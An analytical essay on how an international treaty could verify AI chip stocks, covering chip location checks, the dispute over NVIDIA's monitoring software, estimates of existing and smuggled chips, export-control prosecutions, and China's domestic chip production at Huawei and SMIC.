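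A treaty would therefore need a rule that when a chip stops responding, its owner must explain why within a set time or show the chip to an inspector. This could create a lot of work. If 2% of 20 million chips fail each year and each repair takes a month, about 33,000 chips will be unresponsive on an ordinary day even if nobody is cheating. Inspectors could check many of these together at repair sites, but they would have to do so regularly to stop owners from using repairs as an excuse.

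Optional software has a more obvious weakness, which is that operators can decline to use it. For this reason, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubts that Fleet Intelligence can do much against smuggling. NVIDIA's November rule removes that choice for some cloud companies, but a smuggler's customer has no reason to enrol, and NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from everyone who does. The checks are much more useful alongside a register, because the verifier then knows which chips should respond.

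An owner with physical access to a chip might also extract its secret key. Tee and Happel designed their hardware fingerprints to address this weakness. Scher and Thiergart mention another possible remedy, adding a separate secure processor beside an existing chip.

How serious the weakness is depends on the adversary. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they still deter smuggling for large data centres, because smugglers would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. This is persuasive for commercial smugglers if each chip takes separate work. A government could put more work into each chip, and if it found a flaw common to a whole chip model, each additional chip might take very little. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary with a state's resources, and think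 on-chip location checks probably need better security first.

A chip's true location also does not show who is using it. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running ordinary cloud services for a US company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

### The dispute over back doors

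Hoefer objects more broadly that tracking would burden law-abiding companies and create new security risks, while smugglers evaded it. He is right that owners can disable the signals. He also claims that owners can route the signals through other networks, but rerouting adds delay, so this is a stronger argument against trusting internet addresses than against timing.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that would have let the government decode private calls. Only one commercial phone ever used it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check would not reveal the model on a chip, its data or its calculations. That is a fair answer for a bare timing check, which needs only a signed number,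 whereas Clipper gave the government a way to read content.

Fleet Intelligence collects much more data than a timing check needs. Its readings of power, memory traffic and workload help a company manage its own chips, but a rival government could use them to work out how busy a data centre was. Monitoring software can also have flaws. Lava found its 32 B300s through another NVIDIA monitoring tool that operators had left open to the internet. Lava also reported a flaw that let outsiders crash that tool, and NVIDIA has since fixed it.

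The commercial objection is that buyers may go elsewhere. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in Marketplace's *Should the U.S. put location trackers on AI chips?* that many potential purchasers would rightly be uncomfortable with the surveillance. He argues that making American technology harder for Chinese customers to get gives them more reason to invest in their own. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET thinks trackers could still deter smugglers. The checks might both reduce smuggling and push some lawful buyers towards Huawei.

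China has objected most strongly. In late July 2025, Chinese officials summoned NVIDIA to discuss US location-tracking efforts and alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). China's cybersecurity regulator has also asked NVIDIA whether location-tracking features could act as back doors (hidden ways into a system). NVIDIA denies that they could.

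Other American measures made the suspicion easier to understand. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers. China's state news agency, Xinhua, then accused the United States of running a "surveillance empire", and Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from using the H20 (Garattoni, *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*).

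NVIDIA's main reassurance is that Fleet Intelligence can only monitor chips, not switch them off or change what they do. Customers install it themselves, and anyone can inspect the code. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip either. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before going online, and the original bill also included a study of ways to slow chips down. Beijing therefore has some reason to worry about what later software updates might do, even if the current version works as NVIDIA claims.

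### Whether a treaty with China could use it

Fleet Intelligence would be a poor treaty tool in its present form, because NVIDIA supplies the software, runs the cloud service and controls the certificates. To confirm that American chips were in their declared halls, China would have to trust a company that is subject to US law. The United States might trust NVIDIA's reports more, but it would learn little from them about China's newest computing capacity. The system does not cover Huawei's chips, and NVIDIA said in August 2026 that its revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was near zero (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

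The underlying method is much easier to share than NVIDIA's service. Inspectors could record each chip's public key when the chip enters the register after final testing, and give the list to both governments. Each government could then send its own challenges, check the signatures and time the replies, without relying on NVIDIA or Huawei for the result. Neither government could use the public keys to forge a reply.

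Both sides would still have to be sure that the designers had kept no copies of the secret keys. To address this, each chip could generate its own key internally, with inspectors checking the design and watching the process at the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends that neutral third-party authorities verify how companies make chips, in an approach meant to work even between geopolitical rivals. Such an authority could also oversee the keys.

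The landmark servers would need similar arrangements. Servers outside China are too far from the middle of the country to locate a chip there precisely, and the same is true of the United States. Each side would have to host servers that the other trusted, probably in sealed enclosures that inspectors checked in person. China would have to accept American-approved equipment on its networks, which it might dislike as much as Fleet Intelligence, but it would have the same rights in the United States.

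The timing checks would mostly serve to flag possible problems between on-site inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests this use for exports, with a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Scher and Thiergart see one advantage over physical inspections, because remote checks might reveal only a chip's general location. That could matter for a military site. Under the MIRI draft agreement, however, states would already have to declare the location of every covered cluster, so remote checks would add little secrecy.

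Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to include. According to CafeF, NVIDIA gives each data-centre GPU a digital certificate during manufacture, so the company could in principle supply many of the public keys. Someone would still have to find the chips and persuade or compel their owners to run the software.

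## Finding the chips already sold

Factory counts and transfer notices cover chips made after a treaty begins, but not those that companies and governments already own. One could argue that the existing chips don't need tracking, since new chips will soon outnumber them. The New York Times, as quoted in chipbriefing's *Weekly*, reported in July 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips should double about every nine months. At that rate, today's chips would make up a quarter of the stock in 18 months.

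Scher and colleagues reject this argument because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the stock. The MIRI draft agreement would also cap production, so the old chips would remain a large part of the stock for years.

The search for chips already sold only has to succeed once. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip, none can reach a hidden site after the treaty starts. Inspectors would then be looking for a fixed stock that slowly wears out.

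### Twenty million H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The number almost certainly measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the total as the equivalent of around 20 million H100s.

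The number of physical chips could be somewhat higher or lower than 20 million, because the chips sold in the first nine months of 2025 were faster than an H100 on average, but many older ones are slower. Inspection plans that assume 20 million are only roughly right.

The estimate is a running total of sales up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts NVIDIA's chips from 2022, Google's from 2023 and other designers' from 2024. It leaves out smaller designers. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, but expects this to make little difference because the stock has grown so fast. Chips sold before those dates are missing too, and although they add little computing capacity, a treaty search would still have to find them.

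Koopmanschap and Barten divide the total by owner as follows.

| Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI identifies by name | 15.7 million |
| Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.36 million |

They think further work could trace much of the last two groups, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. The figure is their judgement rather than a count, and elsewhere they give a range from hundreds of thousands to millions. A million H100-equivalents is nearly twice the capacity of the two large data centres that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had in Memphis at the end of 2025.

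The figure of 15.7 million is also less certain than it looks. It matches the estimated holdings of seven American companies. Most of it belongs to the five technology giants that hold 71% of the world's capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, and nearly all the rest belongs to xAI and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Nobody traced the chips to these owners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns Microsoft about 21% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, mainly from analysts' estimates, and converts that into a share of NVIDIA's chips. If NVIDIA's chips make up 60% of the world's capacity, an error of one percentage point in Microsoft's share would change the estimate of its holdings by about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

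The evidence for CoreWeave is much better, because the company has published both chip counts and power capacity. During 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts (MW), or 1,472 watts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. For 2025 it published only the power capacity, from which Epoch AI estimated that it had installed about 247,000 more GPUs. A fleet of that size should have generated about $4.9 billion in revenue in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. An inspectorate could compare chips, power and revenue in the same way for every cloud company. It should then be able to detect a company that had declared only half its fleet, though not one that had left out a few dozen chips.

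Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the remaining NVIDIA chips. National projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore are another large group of buyers. NVIDIA attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to them, though the owners are often private companies. Tesla has about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these owners presumably have nothing to hide, but inspectors would have to contact far more of them to account for each million chips.

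Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* identifies who owns chips but doesn't try to establish where they are. In a separate project, Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centres that hold 15% of the stock, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. That leaves more than 12 million H100-equivalents with a named owner but no publicly known location. The project covered only large sites that outsiders could confirm from public sources, and governments could surely locate more.

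### Four deadlines

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes a search that starts with the largest clusters. The table compares the search's deadlines with the time the smallest cluster in each size range would need to complete a prohibited training run of 10^24 FLOP.

| Clusters above | Authorities find them by | Time for a prohibited run at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
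| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls around or shortly before the time when the smallest cluster in the range could finish such a run. Owners of larger clusters in the same range have more opportunity to cheat. A cluster with 5,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run in 2.3 days but might remain unmonitored until day 10, long enough for four runs.

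The day 1 deadline is plausible only because most of the work would come earlier. Scher and colleagues want governments to monitor clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, train staff, and prepare buildings for chips that have to move, all before the agreement takes effect. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres and stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. These sites could mostly keep running AI models for customers.

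Over the next nine days, the search would turn to server makers' sales records and to the people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, authorities would be investigating AI start-ups and research organisations, and moving clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into secure facilities, with international inspectors accompanying the major transfers. Clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents would take up to two years. This is in tension with Article V, which gives states 120 days to find every covered cluster. Owners would have to report the small clusters by then, but the appendix seems to be written on the assumption that many would not.

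Scher and colleagues expect the early stages to bring most of the world's chips under monitoring, because a few facilities hold the vast majority. The 71% owned by five companies supports this. But their projection comes from fitting a curve to data on known clusters, so it gives little idea of how many chips are at unlisted sites.

### Why small sites are hard to see

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what this equipment looks like at different sizes.

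| Cluster size | Power | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it is unusual for a building of that size. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its air-conditioning units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but these pictures also show only the outside of a building, and a suspected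 state can close its airspace.

Joshua Clymer ran the main test of this, using a program he built to recognise data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are little evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

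Better chips will also make data centers harder to find, because the same computing capacity will draw less power. By Epoch AI's figures, 10,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw nearly 15 MW. About 4,000 B300s provide the same capacity and draw 9 MW, which is already below the level at which Clymer's program was reliable.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, which distinguishes it from most commercial buildings, but not from smelters, paper mills, chip fabs and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. Inspectors could visit that many sites. Scher and colleagues suggest sending them to every aluminium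 smelter to check that nobody has filled one with chips.

At 0.1 MW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a small cluster, so nobody could inspect them all. Utilities need their government's permission to share electricity records, and a site with its own generator would not appear in those records.

These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is actively concealing its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from the compressors and fans of an underground data centre, but they have to be placed nearby, so inspectors could use them to check a suspected site but not to search a whole country. Intercepting communications would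 reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

### Invoices, insiders and buybacks

For smaller clusters, the search must rely on records and people. Scher and colleagues rated each method twice, once for a state searching its own territory and once for other states checking the result. The table gives the smallest cluster for which they consider each method very useful. A dash means they consider it at most somewhat useful.

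| Method | State searching at home | Other states checking |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 16 |
| Inspections | 100 | 100 |
| Interviews and informants | 100 | – |
| Whistleblowers | – | 16 |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Electricity use | – | 10,000 |

These ratings are the drafters' opinions, and some look generous. For small clusters, the drafters rate sales records more highly for foreign inspectors than for domestic authorities, even though they suggest foreign inspectors might see only samples. Sales records are still the best place to start. NVIDIA, AMD, Huawei, smaller chip designers and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo know who bought their products in recent years. Scher and colleagues expect even secret government programmes got their chips through a traceable seller at some point. An official can ask each buyer to show the chips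 or explain where they went, but the trail becomes unreliable once a chip has changed hands a few times.

Whistleblowers can reveal what the records omit, and a single insider could expose a site that no satellite would find. A data centre needs researchers, operators and cooling technicians, and even a secret state project would probably involve many people. Scher and colleagues think a treaty of this kind would come about only if concern about AI were widespread, which would make people more willing to report a violation. However, smaller sites have fewer staff, and a government can choose staff it trusts, so verification can't depend on someone coming forward.

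For clusters below about 100 H100-equivalents, owners may respond better to money than to inspectors. Governments could buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who keep their chips but move them to a monitored facility. At 2025 prices, buying 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. Scher and colleagues would also pay a reduced price for broken chips, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret. Police could monitor illegal dealers and pose as buyers or sellers. These methods should work well on a company that bought two servers and forgot to report them, but would do little about a ministry that was hiding chips on purpose.

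### Smuggling as a test of tracking

China's illegal imports of AI chips offer some evidence of how well tracking works in practice. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so American sellers have had a legal duty to consider where their products went, but many chips still reached China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China and 3% of the world's. The estimate leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad.

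Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. One starts with allegations in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this figure to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

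The other estimate starts with the dealers who sell the chips inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sold per year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who do not use dealers. This produced a median of 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The share of smuggling that gets detected is the weakest input. Epoch assumes a median of about 25%, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. It gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. If 200,000 of the reported chips actually reached China, the true total would be 2 million if investigators detect 10% of smuggling and 250,000 if they detect 80%.

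Two cases account for nearly 90% of the reported chips. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 shows why it is useful to compare deliveries with a count on site, though it doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

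Epoch averaged the two estimates, which may have made the result look more certain than it is. Averaging narrows the interval if the estimates' errors are independent, but these estimates share several cases, and both depend on what journalists found. Epoch also says it is almost certain that more than 300,000 H100-equivalents reached China, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion estimate that goes as low as 180,000.

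The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, made an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It drew on reports from six news outlets and on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate to the end of 2025. Epoch compares the three estimates as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets.

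| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The rough agreement is less reassuring than it would be between independent estimates, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took many of its assumptions about dealers from the same source. Epoch's later total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch assumes smugglers handled more of NVIDIA's newest and fastest chips.

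The smuggled chips may also explain part of the missing million. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers got them through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so its sales figures would include them in the 3.36 million H100-equivalents with other owners. The median smuggling estimate is about a fifth of that group. At the top of Epoch's range, the smuggled chips alone would exceed the million that Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can account for.

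### What the courts have established

Only a small part of the alleged smuggling has led to convictions. The clearest case is Hao Global, a company that pleaded guilty with its owner in October 2025. According to *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling* from Real America's Voice, court documents describe exports and attempted exports of H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. Epoch AI, citing a plea deal, counts 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, which is less than 1% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list of allegations.

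The US Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025 as part of Operation Gatekeeper. It also brought charges alleging that two other men had conspired to evade the controls. On the same day, President Trump said that NVIDIA could sell H200s to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). Such policy changes make smuggling harder to interpret, because its profits depend on what buyers can get legally.

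The Supermicro case is far larger. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men, including company co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. One of them, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the third man is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

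Sun's plea confirms that a conspiracy existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the servers the buyer ordered at the defendants' direction went to China.

There have also been several smaller cases. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with using a front company to export hundreds of NVIDIA GPUs (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Tom's Hardware also reports two cases that are still accusations. Taiwan indicted nine people over B300s, and US authorities arrested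 a technology executive over servers worth $300 million.

The Supermicro indictment is the most useful of these for designing inspections. It alleges that Sun helped to set out dummy servers for a visit by a US Commerce Department officer after the real ones had gone to China. Tom's Hardware adds that workers had moved the real serial numbers onto the dummies. If so, the inspection failed because the officer was checking labels. Requesting a signed reply from each chip should have exposed the dummies, which had no working chips. The indictment also alleges that the buyer had far too little space for all the servers it ordered. A register that compared each delivery with the buyer's data-centre capacity could have flagged this before any inspection.

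The investigation was also slow. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges 29 months later. That may be fast enough to punish smugglers and deter others, but treaty inspectors might have only days before a large hidden cluster finished a prohibited run.

NVIDIA says smuggled chips are of limited use because data centres are complex and the company does not repair or support restricted products. Lack of support is a problem for a commercial buyer, but a government could train its own technicians and use some of the chips for parts.

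The US government also put little money into enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the annual budget for enforcing export controls was about $55 million. The smuggling record therefore reflects a system in which companies knew their first customer, few officials checked what happened after that sale, and the receiving country did not help. A well-funded inspectorate should do better, but nobody has tested how much better.

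### When the receiving state has promised to search

Under export controls, the United States tries to stop chips from reaching China, and the Chinese government has no duty to help. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise them openly. A treaty would require China to find every covered cluster on its territory. The Chinese government could make undeclared clusters illegal, demand companies' purchase records and send police to dealers' warehouses, none of which American officials can do. Private owners would then find it much harder to hide large numbers of chips, so the smuggling figures probably overstate how many they could keep hidden under a treaty.

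A ban would also remove some of the evidence. Journalists and researchers learned about the trade by counting listings and talking to dealers who had little to fear from local police. If the listings disappeared after a treaty, it could mean that the trade had ended or that the dealers had become more careful.

If the government itself wants to hide chips, its police will not help to find them. Smuggled chips would suit a secret state project because their sales records end at a front company in another country. China could round up these chips, declare some and hide the rest. Suppose it declared 600,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips. That is close to Epoch's median estimate, so it might be the whole stock. But Epoch's interval extends to 1.6 million, so China could also be hiding up to a million more. American inspectors could not tell which was true from the estimates alone.

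This uncertainty would shrink if buyers of smuggled chips had a reason to declare them. The compensation that Scher and colleagues propose could help, but only if owners did not expect their declarations to be used against them. The treaty would probably need an amnesty, and the United States would have to accept that Chinese companies could keep, under monitoring, chips they had obtained in violation of American law.

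China would also have reasons to doubt the American declaration. It could not check the declaration against smuggling estimates, because American companies buy these chips legally. The companies with the best sales records are mostly American too, and Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to accept samples chosen by NVIDIA. Seven companies own 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If they left 1% of these out of the declaration, they would be hiding 157,000, about as many as Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China in 2024.

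## Huawei, SMIC and the risk of hidden production

Most of the records an inspectorate would use belong to companies the United States can compel or persuade, such as NVIDIA, AMD and TSMC. China has a separate supply chain, and only Beijing can open its records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese designers have supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Although this is only about 4.5% of the world's stock, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need little more than 1% of these Chinese-designed chips.

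### Who makes China's AI chips

Huawei is by far the largest designer. Its Ascend 910B and 910C provide about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's T-Head provides 70,500, Cambricon 44,000, and Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 26,000 each. ChinaTalk counts more than 2.4 million chips in total, so the average chip has little more than a third of an H100's speed. This may be an overestimate, because ChinaTalk rates a 910C at 0.77 of an H100, while Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, puts it at 60–70% when running language models.

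SMIC is the main foundry for new Chinese AI chips. The US and Dutch governments have kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that SMIC reached 7 nanometres by splitting each fine pattern into several simpler ones and printing them one after another. Each extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce errors, which helps explain why *American Affairs* describes SMIC's yields as often low and inconsistent.

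SMIC aims to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach half a million by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The 2030 goal is hard to believe, since it is about twice the world's output at 3 to 5 nanometres in 2025. Still, the number of sites is growing. Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs whose ownership is unclear. Huali is preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai, according to Reuters reporting cited in a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

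High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the weakest part of China's chip supply chain. CXMT, the country's main memory maker, has not reached mass production of it. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in November 2026, yet Huawei was shipping its own without naming the manufacturer.

Older HBM imports could still support a lot of production. A 910C uses eight stacks, so Samsung's estimated seven million stacks from December 2024 would be enough for 875,000 chips, or about 670,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders do not know how many of those stacks are left.

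### Why the production estimates disagree

Huawei's reported target for 2026 is about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs. The company rates this chip at about half an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, so the target equals roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware expects this number to fall short of demand. Estimates for earlier years differ widely. Where a source gives only a chip count, the table uses ChinaTalk's conversion and shows a range because the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs is unknown.

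| Source | What it covers | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, cited by the House committee | The most Huawei could make in 2025 | 200,000 | 67,000–154,000 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei, January–September 2025 | about 600,000 | about 400,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Huawei's 910B and 910C since early 2024 | 1.25 million | 700,000 |
| CSIS | Projection for the same chips, 2024–2025 | 1.9 million | 640,000–1.5 million |

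SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is even more optimistic about Huawei's output, forecasting that it would be able to make millions of chips within a year, before a shortage of HBM held it back.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. A 910B contains one compute die and a 910C contains two, so the chips ChinaTalk counted would need about 1.9 million dies. TSMC delivered between two and three million, enough to account for all of those chips even if SMIC had made no dies. US officials may have been estimating what Huawei could get from Chinese fabs, while Epoch AI counted finished chips wherever the dies came from.

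This also means that past sales reveal little about SMIC's capacity. If TSMC delivered nearly three million dies and Huawei has used 1.9 million, about a million could remain in storage, enough for 500,000 more 910Cs, or 380,000 H100-equivalents, and fewer if some dies are defective. Any dies SMIC contributed would add to the surplus. A treaty would have to require Huawei to declare unpackaged dies as well as finished chips.

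Estimates based on SMIC's wafer output have a different problem. A fivefold increase to 100,000 wafers a month implies that SMIC started at about 20,000. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43% and Cambricon's at 11%, with 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing for the same production line. Even if capacity stayed at 20,000 wafers a month, Huawei's share would be about 103,000 wafers a year. At 63 large dies per wafer, as for the H100, that would be 6.5 million dies.

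Huawei's target of 750,000 chips is only 12% of that number. The gap may exist because yields are very low, each chip uses more than one die, or most of the wafers are for phone processors. Huawei and SMIC know the reason, but an outsider would need at least the yield and the split between products to work it out.

Huawei's public statements are little help in estimating how many AI chips it makes. In September 2026 it announced that it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many AI chips, to over 370 customers. According to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, the company did not say how many chips a supernode can hold or give a breakdown of shipments.

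Estimates of demand are no better at measuring production. In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino estimated that China needs about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to train and run its models, which nearly matches ChinaTalk's count of chips. The agreement is encouraging, but more than a third of that total is computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so an overestimate of rented chips could hide an underestimate of domestic ones.

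A comment under ChinaTalk's count cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP a second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion FLOP). If that figure is for 16-bit precision, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China. It would equal half as many if it is for 8-bit precision. A treaty declaration would therefore have to state the precision and list the chips behind the total.

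### What Beijing would have to open

The United States can threaten TSMC with a billion-dollar penalty and ask NVIDIA for its sales records. SMIC already faces American restrictions and has little reason to volunteer its records. Export controls can slow SMIC's production, but they don't provide inspectors with access to its wafer logs.

For the counting system to work in China, Beijing would have to provide at least the following:

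- a list of every fab with machines capable of 7-nanometre production, including those that now make simpler chips
- logs of wafers started, finished and scrapped, by customer and product
- access to the packaging and memory plants, including the unnamed source of Huawei's HBM
- inspectors who can enter at short notice and stay

SMIC probably already has records of who gets its wafers, since it could not divide a scarce supply among 15 AI chip companies without them. Inspectors' current access is further from what a treaty would need. According to a House letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, American officials who want to check where an exported chipmaking tool has gone must ask the Chinese authorities for permission, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security personnel then escort them. The delay could give a fab time to move a great deal of equipment.

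Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections as highly feasible and think they could start within a year. They are judging technical feasibility, and they are probably right, because inspectors need no new technology to read logs and count wafers.

Inspectors would find it harder to cross-check records in China than in Taiwan. Huawei designs the processor, supplies its own memory and may control some of the new fabs. If it also packaged the chips, nearly all the evidence could come from one company, much as it could if Samsung made a whole AI chip.

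### What outsiders can learn without permission

Imported equipment is the best starting point for looking for hidden production. China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the major foreign toolmakers. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to the House committee. ASML knows where it delivered each machine. An analyst who knows the types and numbers of tools at a site can estimate the most wafers that site could process, but not how many it makes or which chips are on them.

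This evidence becomes less useful as the machines age. They need software updates, repairs and replacement parts, so a manufacturer that services a machine learns something about where it is and how heavily the fab uses it. But according to the House committee, the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs had upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand components and outside engineers. Such upgrades might not appear in ASML's records. Chinese fabs are also installing more etching, deposition and cleaning tools from domestic companies such as Naura and AMEC, whose sales foreign governments cannot audit.

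ASML's records would lose much more of their value if China built its own EUV machines. CSIS described reports that Huawei was testing a prototype, with a goal of 5-nanometre production by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027. The House committee's 2026 report says China cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale, so if the reports about Huawei were accurate, the project seems to be late.

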